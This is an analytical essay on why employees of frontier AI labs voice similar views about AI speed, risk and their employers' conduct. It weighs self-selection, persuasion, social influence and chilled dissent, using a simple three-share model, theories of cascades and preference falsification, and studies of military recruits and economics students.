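# Why staff at AI labs agree with each other: self-selection, persuasion or silence

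## What staff at AI labs agree on, and three explanations for it

AI labs are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their employees often voice similar views about how fast the technology is moving, how dangerous it is and how well their employer is handling it. *Insider agreement* means that a high share of a lab's staff state the same view on a given claim. There are three competing explanations for it, and an outsider would hear much the same thing in each case. The labs may hire and keep people who already held the view, they may persuade staff with evidence that outsiders never see, or staff who disagree may be keeping quiet.

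The journalist Jasmine Sun found this agreement when she interviewed researchers at frontier labs off the record. She asked what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old with middling grades. She told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi in June 2026 that almost all of them had no idea, called it a scary time and did not expect many jobs to be left. Her interviewees included libertarians, leftists and people with no interest in politics, and they held a wide range of opinions about AI. Sun was not running a survey, and some of the people she spoke to were friends, so this is an impression, but they could speak without worrying about being named in print.

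### The speed claim, the risk claim and the conduct claim

Staff may agree on three different claims. The *speed claim* is that AI is advancing very fast. The *risk claim* is that AI carries severe risks, including human extinction. The *conduct claim* is that their own employer is behaving acceptably in the circumstances.

None of these claims implies the others. An engineer can accept the speed claim and expect mostly good results, while another can think progress will soon stall and still fear what criminals will do with today's models. It is less obvious what someone worried about the risks should do, because that depends on whether it helps to have a careful company at the front of a dangerous race. In a 2023 review of jobs at leading labs, the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours thought that a careful project in the lead could be crucial to preventing a catastrophe, but that an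 uncareful or merely unlucky one could be a huge danger. It added that outsiders have a hard time judging which labs are getting the balance right. Two people who give the same odds of disaster can therefore disagree about whether to work at a leading lab.

In September 2026, two Anthropic researchers largely agreed on the risk claim but publicly disagreed on the conduct claim. Jacob Coxon, who had also worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic over what he saw as irresponsible development (MPR News, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). In his statement, which the Croatian site Dalmacija Danas printed in translation (*Radio je najmoćniji AI na svijetu, ali je dao otkaz*), he wrote that neither company acts responsibly, that people at Anthropic understand the stakes well, and that the company stays in the race because it trusts nobody else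 to run it responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals their developers intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026). Hubinger put the chance that AI kills everyone in the next decade at over 10%, but he also maintained that the company was trying as hard as it could, according to Insider.gr's *«Η AI θα σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»*.

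By late 2026, lab staff were widely and openly making the claims about speed and risk. More than 1,000 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about the danger that AI capabilities will advance beyond human control, and OpenAI and Anthropic both welcomed it (Gold, 2026, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*).

The conduct claim is openly disputed. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources and describes employees who fear that executives will choose profits over safety, including several who feel that executives have lost touch with how severe the risks are. Some insiders believe the problem of controlling the most advanced models is fixable, while others say the companies should stop training new models altogether. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots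 rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that several people still employed at Anthropic endorsed Coxon's concerns. OpenAI's spokesperson told Mills about new safety requirements that could slow its releases, and Anthropic's told her that the company may hold back even when that costs it money. Mills's sources chose to talk to a reporter, and some work outside the two companies, so her article shows that the dispute exists but not how many employees are on each side.

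### Self-selection, persuasion and chilling

*Self-selection* means that staff agree because people who already held the view applied, got the job and stayed. Suppose an engineer named Ruth has believed since graduate school that machines will outdo human scientists within her working life. She applies to two labs whose founders say the same thing and turns down an offer from a bank. Her interviewers like her sense of urgency. Three years later she gives a pollster the same answer she would have given before she applied.

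*Attrition* is self-selection through exit. When people who disagree leave, the share of agreement among the rest rises, even though none of them has changed their mind. Coxon's career is an example of self-selection through both entry and exit. According to Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because Anthropic was known for its safety efforts. He found those efforts sincere, but came to think that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses human abilities without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown. His resignation removed a critic from any later count of opinion at Anthropic.

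*Persuasion* means that staff change their private views after joining because of evidence or arguments they meet inside the lab. Pavel, also invented, joins a lab's security team believing that talk of rapid progress is salesmanship. In his fourth month, an unreleased model takes one night to find a flaw in the company's software that his team had missed for a year. He reads the logs, reruns the test and revises his forecast. An outside sceptic who saw the same logs should revise their forecast in the same direction. Labs seem to have such evidence, since Mills reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Persuasion can also make staff more critical of their employer. For example, the logs might equally convince Pavel that the lab's safeguards are poor.

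*Chilling* means that staff hold back disagreement because they expect to lose something by voicing it. Joan, the last of the invented employees, thinks her lab cut short the safety tests on its newest model. She tells her husband but says nothing at the staff meeting, because some of her shares have not vested yet and she remembers a critic who lost his project. Her view has not changed since she read the test report.

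By this definition, chilling depends on what Joan expects, so it can occur even if her manager would have thanked her for speaking up. It therefore depends only partly on who is right when a company and its critics disagree about a dismissal. In autumn 2026, OpenAI fired three safety staff, who warned that the firings were having a chilling effect on their former colleagues (KJZZ, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information and that it does not dismiss people for raising concerns. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, an employee who believes the three were fired for raising concerns has a reason to keep quiet.

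The risk of speaking out also varies from person to person. Curi described elite researchers whose skills are so scarce that they can clash with executives on social media and keep their jobs. Joan presumably has less freedom to dissent. A few famous scientists could therefore dissent loudly even if many staff below them keep quiet.

### Social influence

A fourth process, *social influence*, resembles persuasion, except that colleagues, status or pay change someone's private views without any evidence. In its 2023 review, 80,000 Hours warned of the risk that "you change your mind without ever encountering an argument that you'd currently endorse". Its example was an employee who comes to care less about the safety of AI systems only because the people around her care less. 80,000 Hours thought this worry had become less important as the labs grew more concerned about the risks of AI, but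 it still advised readers to take it into account.

Social influence is easy to mistake for persuasion. In both cases, an employee's view changes after she joins and she sincerely holds the new one, so an anonymous survey would record the same answer. She can usually give reasons, too, because a lab is full of arguments for the views that are common there, and even somebody whose opinion has drifted for other reasons can easily find several good ones. The difference is whether she would have come to the same view if the same evidence had reached her somewhere else, among people whose approval and money meant nothing to her, and she can't easily test that.

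In *Jay Bailey's Shortform*, Bailey described applying for several jobs, including one on a safety team at Google DeepMind. As a precaution he did not think he needed, he promised himself and several people close to him that if he joined a frontier lab, he would donate everything he earned beyond what a less lucrative job would pay. Almost at once the lab job attracted him less, although he had no offer, lived well below his means and had not noticed the money affecting him before. Even afterwards, he could not feel the money's influence when he thought about the job by itself. He noticed it only when he compared the job with and without the promise.

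Bailey thought the pledge had removed an attraction, but a commenter suggested that giving away a large sum may simply feel like a loss, in which case the pledge created an aversion. Either way, his report is about one person's desire for a job, and extending it to beliefs about AI takes a further inference. Bailey did make that inference about himself. He listed the possibility that he would falsely decide that alignment isn't very hard as one of the ways joining a lab might do harm.

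Persuasion and social influence are not fully distinct, because a colleague's opinion can itself be evidence. If she has spent five years testing models, it is reasonable to give her judgement some weight. A workable rule is to call it persuasion when she passes on an observation or argument that the listener could check, and social influence when the listener is swayed merely because everybody agrees. Many conversations contain both.

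### Selection, discussion and pressure: an exchange on LessWrong

In 2026 a researcher who had spent several years in AI safety, mostly building up the field, discussed on the forum LessWrong how a job at Anthropic might affect their opinions. A reader had warned that people who join a lab to "be in the room" tend to absorb its groupthink while believing they will be the exception. The researcher answered that three things determine whether somebody in the room shares an organisation's outlook. The first is selection, meaning who wanted to be there. The second is discussion with colleagues, which changes people's views. The third is what the researcher called systematic pressures, such as the greedy part of a person that wants the salary to continue, and the researcher used Bailey's pledge as the example.

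The researcher then predicted that if a year at Anthropic left them with surprisingly Anthropic-like views, they would attribute this mostly to selection and discussion, and they regarded discussion as "broadly good". They considered pressure harmful and granted that most people are susceptible to it, but thought their own history of independence made it unlikely to affect them much. This is only a guess, and Bailey also had reasons to think he was unaffected.

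The reply challenged the researcher's assumption that discussion was harmless. If people joined the lab because they were inclined to its views, and money and status have since nudged some of them further, a newcomer hears opinions that have already been filtered. Even if the salary doesn't sway her directly, it will still influence her through her colleagues. She may also count ten colleagues who agree as ten separate judgements, although the same hiring process selected all of them. This can happen even when everyone argues in good faith. The commenter added that lab staff now hand over more and more of their thinking to AI systems, so a newcomer may absorb a model's opinions from colleagues who repeat them as their own.

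The objection is a strong reason not to defer to colleagues' verdicts, but a weaker reason to doubt what they can demonstrate. A test result can be true even if the people who ran the test had a stake in it, although they may have chosen which results to show. Pavel, who reran the test himself, has better reason to believe the result than a colleague who took his word for it.

This list has self-interest where the one above has silence. The researcher wanted to know what might change their own beliefs. Silence changes nobody's beliefs, and people generally know when they are holding back. The puzzle about insider agreement starts with what staff say, and people can make matching statements without sharing a belief. Leaving out silence would therefore mean treating every statement from a lab employee as sincere. Self-interest is also needed, because a sincere belief may not rest on evidence.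 In the terms used here, self-interest produces social influence when it alters what someone thinks, and chilling when it alters only what they say. The same unvested shares can do either.

### Private and public views

A person's *private view* is what they believe, and their *public view* is what they say when others can tell who is speaking. Ruth's and Pavel's private and public views match. Joan's would match too if she said what she believes. If she instead praised the safety tests at the meeting, that would be *preference falsification*, which means stating in public a view one does not privately hold.

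Coxon alleges that many executives and leading researchers choose their words carefully in public to sound reasonable, and says he has heard the same people express fear in private. People who distrust the industry often suspect the opposite, that staff exaggerate the power and danger of AI because it makes good advertising. Nobody else can check Coxon's account of these conversations. If he is right, the public record understates how widely insiders accept the risk claim, while chilling of Joan's kind would make it overstate how widely they accept the conduct claim.

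Ruth, Pavel and Joan could all work on the same corridor. A manager who saw no objection would count all three as agreeing, though each would have a different reason for not objecting. One explanation can also lead to another. Once several critics have left, those who remain are more isolated and may expect worse consequences for speaking up, so attrition leads to chilling. Different explanations can also apply to different claims. Staff at a single lab might accept the speed claim because of what they have seen there, accept the risk claim because they already believed it when they arrived, and let the conduct claim pass because they fear the consequences of objecting.

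Each explanation gives the agreement a different value as evidence about AI and has a different remedy. If staff were persuaded, labs can release the evidence or show it to independent evaluators, so that outsiders can judge whether it convinces them too. Self-selection can be countered with wider recruitment and reviewers who never wanted to work at a lab, and chilling with legal protection and anonymous channels for objections. The remedies for social influence are mostly personal. Bailey recommended his donation pledge to anyone joining a lab to reduce the risk of extinction, and 80,000 Hours advised lab employees to spend time with the safety community outside and to stay financially and psychologically ready to leave.

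A remedy may do very little if it addresses the wrong cause of agreement. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin called on staff to object loudly and sometimes to quit and speak in public. He argued that outside pressure works partly because companies fear their own employees will decide the company is in the wrong, which would hurt hiring and retention. This strategy needs employees who already disagree in private or could come to disagree. A lab that had hired only people like Ruth, and whose doubters had all left, would have few such employees.

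## What each explanation predicts, with a worked example

A lab full of Ruths and a lab full of Joans could give a reporter the same answer, but their staff should differ in what they thought before they applied, what they tell an anonymous pollster and what they say after they leave. Each explanation has an older theory behind it, from psychology, economics or political science, and simple arithmetic shows which measurements would distinguish the explanations.

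### Self-selection: Schneider's model

The psychologist Benjamin Schneider set out the attraction-selection-attrition model in a 1987 address. Jackson and Chung (2008), in *The People Make the Place Complicated*, quote his central claim that "the attributes of people ... are the fundamental determinants of organizational behavior". In the model, people are drawn to organisations whose members resemble them. The organisation then hires the applicants who are most like its existing staff, and those who don't fit in eventually leave. Each round makes the staff more alike, which affects who applies next, so Schneider expected an organisation's staff to become less varied over time.

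Schneider did not specify which psychological characteristics would converge. Applying his model to beliefs about AI assumes that applicants and interviewers treat such beliefs as part of "fitting in". This seems plausible for a company whose founders talk about human extinction, since some applicants will find that serious and others absurd. The evidence from other employers is mixed. *Personality and organizations*, by Schneider, Smith and colleagues, found that about 13,000 managers in 142 American organisations tended to resemble their own colleagues in personality. But *Do People Make the Place?*, by Bretz, Ash and Dreher, found only weak support for the attraction step, and *Reframing Turnover/Personality Research in the Context of the Attraction-Selection-Attrition Hypothesis* found no link between similarity of personality and who left.

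If self-selection explains why staff agree, their agreement adds no evidence beyond the opinions they held before they joined. Ruth may have formed her view by reading carefully and thinking well, but it deserves the same weight it had when she was in graduate school, however many like-minded people the lab has hired.

### Persuasion: Aumann's theorem

Staff who see the same evidence should reach similar conclusions, and under some conditions they should agree even if each has seen different evidence. In *Agreeing to Disagree*, Aumann (1976) proved that two people with the same priors must have equal posteriors for an event if those posteriors are common knowledge. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before seeing the evidence, and a posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. Something is common knowledge between two people if both know it, each knows that the other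 knows it, and so on without end.

Suppose Pavel thinks there is a 30% chance that a new model could carry out a cyberattack unaided, and a colleague with the same priors puts it at 80%. Pavel can infer that she has seen something alarming, so he raises his estimate. If he only goes to 50%, she can infer that he has seen something reassuring, and she lowers hers. They can continue until neither learns anything from the other's number, and by then the numbers match. Econlib (2015) quotes the economists Cowen and Hanson, who call someone's opinion "a powerful summary of everything that person knows". Aaronson showed in *The Complexity of Agreement* that two such people can come close to agreement in a conversation of reasonable length.

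However, two people can agree without having pooled what they know. Imagine that a safeguard fails if and only if two independent tests give different results, and that each test is equally likely to come out either way. Pavel sees one result and his colleague sees the other. Each puts the chance of failure at 50% and knows that the other does too, so exchanging probabilities won't change their estimates. If they showed each other the results, they would know for certain whether the safeguard fails.

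Aumann's theorem also applies to outside experts who read the forecasts that lab staff publish. If the two groups shared priors and trusted each other to be honest and rational, they should converge even if no outsider ever saw a lab's logs. If they keep disagreeing, at least one of those conditions must be failing. Their priors may differ because people's priors influenced whether they joined a lab, which is self-selection. Outsiders may also suspect that staff are shading their answers, in which case they can't infer the evidence from the forecasts. So evidence can genuinely persuade staff inside a lab, yet their opinions may fail to convince anyone outside unless that evidence becomes public.

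### Copying: informational cascades

Staff can also come to agree by copying each other. An informational cascade occurs when someone does best to follow the people ahead of her regardless of her own information (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992, *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*).

In the basic model, people decide one after another whether to adopt something that is equally likely to be good or worthless. Each person gets a private signal that is right with probability *q*, where *q* is more than one half. She can see what everyone before her chose, but not their signals.

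The first person follows her signal, so the second can infer what it was. If his own signal agrees with hers, he makes the same choice. If it conflicts, the evidence is balanced and he tosses a coin. Suppose that both adopt and that *q* is 75%. Two adoptions are 4.2 times as likely if the thing is good as if it is worthless. A bad signal is three times as likely if the thing is worthless as if it is good, so a third person who gets one still thinks there is about a 58% chance that the thing is good, and she adopts. She would have adopted with a good signal too, so the fourth person learns nothing from her choice and is in the same position, as is everyone after him.

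With signals of this quality, the group ends up in the correct cascade 81% of the time and in the wrong one 19% of the time, and adding more people, even a thousand, doesn't improve the odds. If just eleven people voted according to their own signals, the majority would be right about 97% of the time.

Bikhchandani and colleagues deliberately studied the case in which people learn least from each other, because they see only each other's choices. If people can also see each other's signals, a long enough run of contrary signals will change what the group does. A lab whose staff read each other's test logs is more like this second case. A lab where newcomers mostly hear that all the senior people think AI will soon do most research is more like the first, especially if the most respected scientist speaks first. In the model, if the best-informed person decides first, everyone else follows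 her and the group uses only her information.

Cascades are also fragile because they depend on a few early choices, so even a public signal weaker than any one person's private signal can break them. When Bikhchandani and colleagues added occasional public signals to the model, an average of one signal per thousand people raised the chance of ending in the correct cascade from 81% to 86%, and ten per thousand raised it to 98%. By contrast, conformity that comes from punishment or a wish to fit in grows stronger as more people join. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the later theory and reported the same main results, including inaccurate decisions and fragile mass behaviour.

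A person in a cascade acts rationally and needn't care about status or pay. Cascades still count as social influence here because she learns her colleagues' conclusions but gets no evidence she could check, and after the first few people, each further conclusion adds no new information.

### Chilling: the spiral of silence and preference falsification

One of the two main theories of why people hide disagreement is the spiral of silence, proposed by the German researcher Elisabeth Noelle-Neumann. She argued that people who feel outnumbered keep quiet, which makes their side look smaller and gives the next person more reason to keep quiet. AURA Lab's *Spiral of silence*, a university summary, traces the theory to the West German election of 1965, when the two main parties were level in voters' intentions but expectations about who would win swung sharply. In the summary's workplace example,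 several employees doubt a proposal but nod along, and each takes the others' silence for agreement. If most of the staff had doubts, this would be *pluralistic ignorance*, in which most members of a group privately disagree with a view but think the others hold it.

Fuchs et al. (1991), in *Determinanten oeffentlicher Kommunikationsbereitschaft*, found in a special survey that people's readiness to speak in public was unrelated to whether they thought they were in the majority. This counts against the theory's central step, that feeling outnumbered is enough to silence people. It counts less against chilling at a lab, where Joan may be worried about her shares and her manager, and would be even if she knew that half her colleagues agreed with her.

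The economist Timur Kuran's theory includes such rewards and penalties. Kuran (1989), in *Sparks and prairie fires*, wanted to explain why revolutions surprise even the people who lead them. He defined a private preference as the position someone would take in a secret ballot. When she declares a position in public, she weighs two things:

Value of declaring a position = reputation + integrity

The reputation term is what she gains or loses by being known to hold the position, and it grows with the share of people who publicly support the same side. The integrity term is highest when she says what she believes and falls as her statement moves further from her private preference. Kuran left out the benefit of changing the government because one person's declaration hardly affects the result. People with strong objections will therefore speak out while the opposition is still small, and mild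 critics will wait until it is large.

When people speak out only if they expect enough others to, public opinion can have tipping points. In one of Kuran's examples, universal public support for the government is stable, and so is universal opposition. If people expect less than 20% of the population to oppose the government, the opposition dwindles to nothing. If they expect more, the strongest critics speak out, which makes it safe for slightly milder critics, and so on until everyone has switched. In another example, a fifth of the population completely opposes the government in private, but nobody opposes it in public. Kuran also cited the case of Iran, where the CIA judged the Shah's position very secure in a study 16 months before the monarchy ended. Even Ayatollah Khomeini told associates in the spring of 1978 that the Shah would survive.

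Small differences between people can decide whether dissent spreads. Granovetter (1978) defined a person's threshold for joining a riot as the proportion of the group she would have to see join first. Suppose a hundred employees all privately doubt their lab's safety tests. One will speak up alone, another will speak up once one person has, a third once two have, and so on up to the last, who needs ninety-nine. All hundred end up speaking. Now suppose the employee who needed one person to speak first needs two instead. The first critic speaks, nobody joins him, and he looks like a crank, even though all hundred still doubt the tests.

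Kuran's analysis suggests that publishing an anonymous poll could bring hidden dissent at a lab to the surface by changing how many critics people expect. A law against retaliation could also do so by making it less risky to speak. But growing private worry might produce no visible change for a long time. Kuran argued that it can help make a revolution possible but can't start one without a change in expectations or incentives.

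Staff can be quiet in a lab with no dissenters or in one with many. A sudden burst of criticism doesn't settle which kind of lab it was. If the criticism follows an accident, some critics may have changed their minds because of it. Only a record of their private views from before the accident could show whether they had been hiding disagreement.

### A model with three numbers

A small model makes it possible to compare the explanations. Take any claim, such as the claim that the employer handles risk acceptably, and define three shares:

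- *h* is the share of staff who already agreed with the claim when they joined.
- *p* is the share of the rest who come to agree after joining.
- *c* is the share of the remaining dissenters who say they agree.

Private agreement, *A*, is what a perfectly trusted anonymous poll would find:

*A* = *h* + *p*(1 − *h*)

Public agreement, *S*, is the share who say in named answers that they agree:

*S* = *A* + *c*(1 − *A*)

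Open dissent, 1 − *S*, therefore equals (1 − *h*)(1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). Each process removes part of the dissent that the earlier ones left, and any values of *h*, *p* and *c* that give the same product result in the same public agreement. The four invented labs below all have 90% public agreement.

| Lab | *h* | *p* | *c* | Private agreement (*A*) | Public agreement (*S*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
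| Selection | 90% | 0 | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| Persuasion | 50% | 80% | 0 | 90% | 90% |
| Silence | 50% | 0 | 80% | 50% | 90% |
| Mixture | 70% | one third | one half | 80% | 90% |

Suppose each lab has 1,000 staff. In the selection lab, 900 people like Ruth arrived agreeing, and nobody changed their mind or hid their view afterwards. In the persuasion lab, 500 arrived agreeing and 400 of the other 500 changed their minds, as Pavel did. In the silence lab, 500 also arrived agreeing and nobody changed their mind, but 400 of the other 500 say they agree when they don't, as Joan does at her worst. In the mixed lab, 700 arrived agreeing, 100 changed their minds later and 100 are pretending to agree.

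A reporter who interviews staff by name would hear 900 people agree and 100 disagree at each of these labs. Interviewing more people wouldn't help, because *S* is 90% at all of them.

Two further measurements would distinguish them. One is what staff believed when they joined, which gives *h*, and the other is an anonymous poll, which gives *A*. The remaining shares then follow:

*p* = (*A* − *h*) / (1 − *h*)

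*c* = (*S* − *A*) / (1 − *A*)

In the mixture lab, agreement rises from 70% at hiring to 80% in the anonymous poll, so a third of the initial dissenters changed their minds. It rises again to 90% in named answers, so half of the remaining dissenters are hiding their views. If dissent suddenly became safe, public agreement would fall to 50% in the silence lab and to 80% in the mixture lab, but it would stay at 90% in the other two.

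### How the measurements can mislead

The evidence for self-selection is a difference between new staff and the people the lab could have hired. A high *h* isn't enough, because if 70% of all qualified engineers accept the speed claim, a lab that hired them at random would also have an *h* of 70%.

Views recorded at hiring may also be unreliable, because Joan may already have had reasons to hide her opinion at her job interview. Suppose 400 of the 500 dissenters in the silence lab told their interviewers what they thought the interviewers wanted to hear. The hiring records would show 90% agreement, the same as the named answers today, and the lab would look like the selection lab. If an anonymous poll then found 50% agreement, hundreds of people would seem to have become disillusioned, though nobody had changed their mind. Statements that people made before they thought of applying are safer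 evidence.

Staff may not trust the anonymous poll either. If half of the 400 hidden dissenters in the silence lab suspect that the company can identify them, the poll will show private agreement of 70%, and the formulas will imply that 40% of the initial dissenters were persuaded, when in fact none were. Pollsters have methods to limit this problem, but any error that remains tends to make chilling look like persuasion.

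Comparing totals can also hide changes in opposite directions, because the model assumes that nobody who agreed at the start later stops agreeing. In the mixture, 100 of the 700 who arrived in agreement might have become critics while 200 of the 300 others came to agree. The total would still be 800, but 300 people would have changed their minds instead of 100. An observer would have to track individuals to notice this.

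Staff could also agree with some claims more in private than in public. If Coxon is right that insiders voice more fear in private, *S* is lower than *A* for the risk claim, and the formula gives a negative *c*.

### Attrition

The model also leaves out departures. Suppose a lab hires 1,000 people, of whom 500 agree with a claim. Over a few years, 444 of those who don't agree leave and everyone else stays. The lab now has 556 staff, and about 90% of them agree with the claim, although nobody has changed their mind or hidden their view.

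An anonymous poll and named interviews would both find 90% agreement. If the observer compares this with the views of the whole intake, agreement has risen from 50% to 90%, as in the persuasion lab. If she has hiring records only for the people who are still there, she will find that 90% of them agreed from the start, as in the selection lab. She would need data on the people who left to find out what happened.

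If the intake is evenly split, eight out of nine dissenters have to leave to produce 90% agreement. If 800 of the 1,000 agree when they join, only 111 of the 200 dissenters have to leave. Ordinary turnover could hide these departures, especially as some of those who agree will also leave for reasons unrelated to AI. Attrition raises agreement only if dissenters leave at a higher rate than everyone else, and a high turnover rate doesn't show that they do unless someone also knows what the leavers thought.

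### Persuasion or social influence

A final ambiguity concerns *p*, which counts persuasion and social influence together because an anonymous poll can't tell them apart.

The timing of changes in opinion could help distinguish the effect of evidence from social influence. If inside evidence persuades people, opinions should shift soonest among staff who have access to it, such as those who test unreleased models. Social influence should also affect an accountant who never sees a test result but eats with the researchers every day. Comparing long-serving staff with new ones is a weaker test, because a lab may have attracted more committed people when it was small and little known than it does once it is famous and pays well.

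Another test uses topics on which staff have no inside information, such as whether a particular country will pass a law on AI. If staff agree with each other on these topics far more than similar people outside the labs do, something other than shared evidence is contributing. They may already have had the same outlook when they arrived, so observers would also need to know whether the agreement grew after they joined.

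Forecasts with a definite outcome can test whether the agreement is evidence that staff are right. Staff who learned from inside evidence should forecast better than well-informed outsiders on questions the evidence bears on, such as what AI models will be able to do in a year. Their advantage should shrink once the lab publishes the evidence. Staff who were selected for a view could also do well if the view is right, so staff should be compared with outsiders who held the same view all along. This test works for the speed claim, which produces many short-term predictions, but hardly at all for the claim that AI could cause human extinction.

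The table sets out what an observer should expect if one process were the only one at work.

| Explanation | Views before hiring | Change with tenure | Anonymous and named answers | Views of leavers | Topics without private information | Accuracy of forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-selection at entry | Already agree, more often than others the lab could have hired | None | Same | Similar to those who stay | Agree wherever the topic is part of the same outlook | Equal to outsiders with the same outlook |
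| Attrition | Mixed across the whole intake | Individuals don't change, but agreement rises as dissenters go | Same among those who remain | Mostly disagree, and did so before leaving | Agree on the issues that drive people out | Those who stay do no better than those who left |
| Persuasion | Mixed | Views shift when staff gain access to evidence | Same | Keep the view after leaving | No more agreement than among similar outsiders | Better than outsiders where inside evidence is relevant, until it is public |
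| Social influence | Mixed | Views shift with time among colleagues, with or without access to evidence | Same | View may fade away from colleagues and pay | Agreement grows here too | No better than outsiders |
| Chilling | Mixed | Private views stay the same, while public agreement rises once staff see a cost to dissent | More agreement in named answers | Disagree openly if free to speak | Public agreement on whatever the employer is sensitive about | Named forecasts are a poorer guide than anonymous ones |

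## How selection, influence and silence have been separated in other occupations

The three-number model requires knowing what staff believed before they joined, what they believe now and what they say when others can identify them. Social scientists have measured these things, usually one or two at a time, among soldiers, economics students, company employees and husbands in Saudi Arabia. Outside researchers could try the same methods at an AI lab, but a lab is a small, rich workplace where the evidence changes every few months, and some of its staff's opinions will turn out to be true or false.

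### Surveying people before they join: American recruits

Members of the American armed forces are more patriotic and more conservative than the average civilian, according to *Distinctive Military Attitudes among U.S. Enlistees, 1976-1997* (2000). Either people with these attitudes are more likely to enlist or the military instills them, and a survey of serving soldiers can't show which.

Monitoring the Future, a long-running American survey, starts earlier, questioning about 16,000 high school seniors each year. Its researchers contact some of them again after graduation, when some have enlisted and others have gone to college or taken civilian jobs. The researchers can then compare the recruits with their former classmates before and after the recruits enlisted.

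*Youth Attitudes and Military Service* (Bachman, Freedman-Doan and O'Malley, 2000) summarizes the results for a US Defense Department agency. It attributes the differences mainly to self-selection, because most of the attitudes that set recruits apart were already there in high school and stayed largely the same after they enlisted. Recruits did change on some topics, and a year or two after graduation they saw a much greater need for military spending than they had in high school. They had also come to support American military supremacy more, while their classmates in civilian life, especially those at college, had come to support it less.

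Someone who copied this design but compared soldiers with college students only after graduation would see a wide gap and might attribute all of it to the army, although part of it arose because the students' views changed. The recruits' change of view on spending is also ambiguous. Seeing worn-out equipment may have persuaded them, or they may have picked up the outlook of people whose pay comes out of that budget, which would be social influence.

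A panel for AI would have to start with people who might join a lab, such as doctoral students in machine learning, and keep surveying all of them, including those who end up at universities or banks. The main obstacle is the small number who would join a lab. If researchers signed up 3,000 students and 2% joined a leading lab, they would have 60 recruits, and a percentage based on 60 people has a margin of error of up to 13 points.

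The military researchers had a milder version of this problem, since only about 73 in 1,000 male students in the late 1990s said they would definitely serve. But such plans predicted enlistment well. Of the men who left school between 1984 and 1991 definitely expecting to enlist, 70% did so within five or six years. Researchers could similarly ask doctoral students whether they intend to apply to a lab, and recruit more of those who do for the study.

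But a student who plans to join a lab may already have started to think like an insider. If she has spent two years reading what lab researchers post online and hopes to work with them, the panel will record her view as one she brought with her, even though the lab's staff helped to form it. Surveying people earlier would help, but it is hard to predict which 18-year-olds will be training AI models at 28.

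A gap of a year or two between surveys is also long for AI. An engineer who answers when he joins a lab and again a year later will have seen a year of public releases as well as whatever the lab showed him. Only the students who never joined can show how far public events alone would have changed his views, so they would have to follow the field as closely as he does.

### Comparing people as their exposure grows: economics students

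Critics have long accused economics of making its students selfish, because much of the theory assumes that people pursue their own interests. Frey and Meier (2003), in *Are Political Economists Selfish and Indoctrinated?*, tested this with records from the University of Zurich. Every semester, students renewing their registration could donate 7 Swiss francs (about $4.20) to a loan fund for needy students and 5 francs (about $3) to a fund for foreign students. The records covered 96,783 decisions by 28,586 students over five semesters, from winter 1998/99 to winter 2000/01.

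Overall, 61.8% of economics students gave to at least one fund, compared with 68.7% of other students. A gap already existed among new students, who had to decide before their first lecture. Among them, 68.0% of economics students gave, compared with 72.8% of the others. Estimating *h* requires this kind of measurement.

Frey and Meier then looked for a further fall in giving as the students learned more economics. Zurich students enter the main stage of their degree after about two years and a set of exams, and economics students at this stage were 6.9 percentage points less likely to give than the general pattern predicted. But many students fail those exams, so the gap may reflect attrition rather than a change of mind. The students who reached the main stage may have been less generous all along.

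To get around this problem, Frey and Meier compared each student with themselves at different times. This comparison can only use the 7,129 students who changed their decision at least once. Extra semesters of economics, reaching the main stage and starting a doctorate all made no statistically significant difference to their giving. The apparent effect of the main stage had come from which students reached it.

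Despite the large dataset, Frey and Meier's estimate for reaching the main stage is imprecise, and is compatible with anything from a 28% fall in an economics student's odds of giving to a 75% rise. Among students who changed their decision at some point, those in other subjects became more likely to give after their first semester, and economics students didn't. Frey and Meier took this to mean that economics students' behaviour stayed the same. But the gap between the groups grew, so an early influence could have kept economics students from becoming more generous.

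Zurich students specialising in business and those specialising in economics proper take the same course for their first two years. During those years, 61% of the future business students donated, compared with 73% of the future economists. Nearly all of the selection effect therefore came from people heading for business. An average for "economists" hid this difference, and an average for "lab staff" could hide a similar one between safety researchers and the sales department.

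Bauman and Rose (2011), in *Selection or indoctrination*, ran a similar test at the University of Washington, tracking students' donations and the microeconomics courses they took. Between 1999 and 2002, students registering for classes online each quarter could give $3 to WashPIRG, a left-leaning activist group, and $3 to Affordable Tuition Now, which lobbied for reasonable fees and financial aid (Bauman, The New York Times, 2011).

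Neither study found that economics training made students who specialised in the subject less likely to give. The students who were less generous from the start were mainly business students in Zurich and economics majors in Washington. Frey and Meier concluded that the charge against economists was unfounded, but Bauman and Rose found that economics courses made students from other subjects less likely to donate. Frey and Meier would probably have missed such an effect, because they counted semesters of economics only for students enrolled in economics as their subject, so a law student who took one economics course was part of their comparison group.

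One possible explanation is that people who choose a subject have already absorbed much of its outlook, so teaching changes them less than it changes those who come to it casually. If the same is true of AI labs, influence will be hard to detect among researchers, who may have argued about AI for years before they applied. A recruiter or a lawyer who had never thought about the subject might change much more.

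The economist Steven Landsburg objected that students who refuse to fund these two groups may not be selfish, since they may simply dislike a left-leaning group's politics (Econlib, 2011). In Stand-Up Economist's *Discuss my NY Times op-ed here*, Bauman accepted that this was a fair point about WashPIRG but thought it was weaker for the tuition group, and he noted that Zurich's funds for needy and foreign students had produced the same pattern. Behaviour is hard to fake, but the reasons for it can be unclear, as when an AI researcher sells her shares because she has lost faith in the company or because she wants a house.

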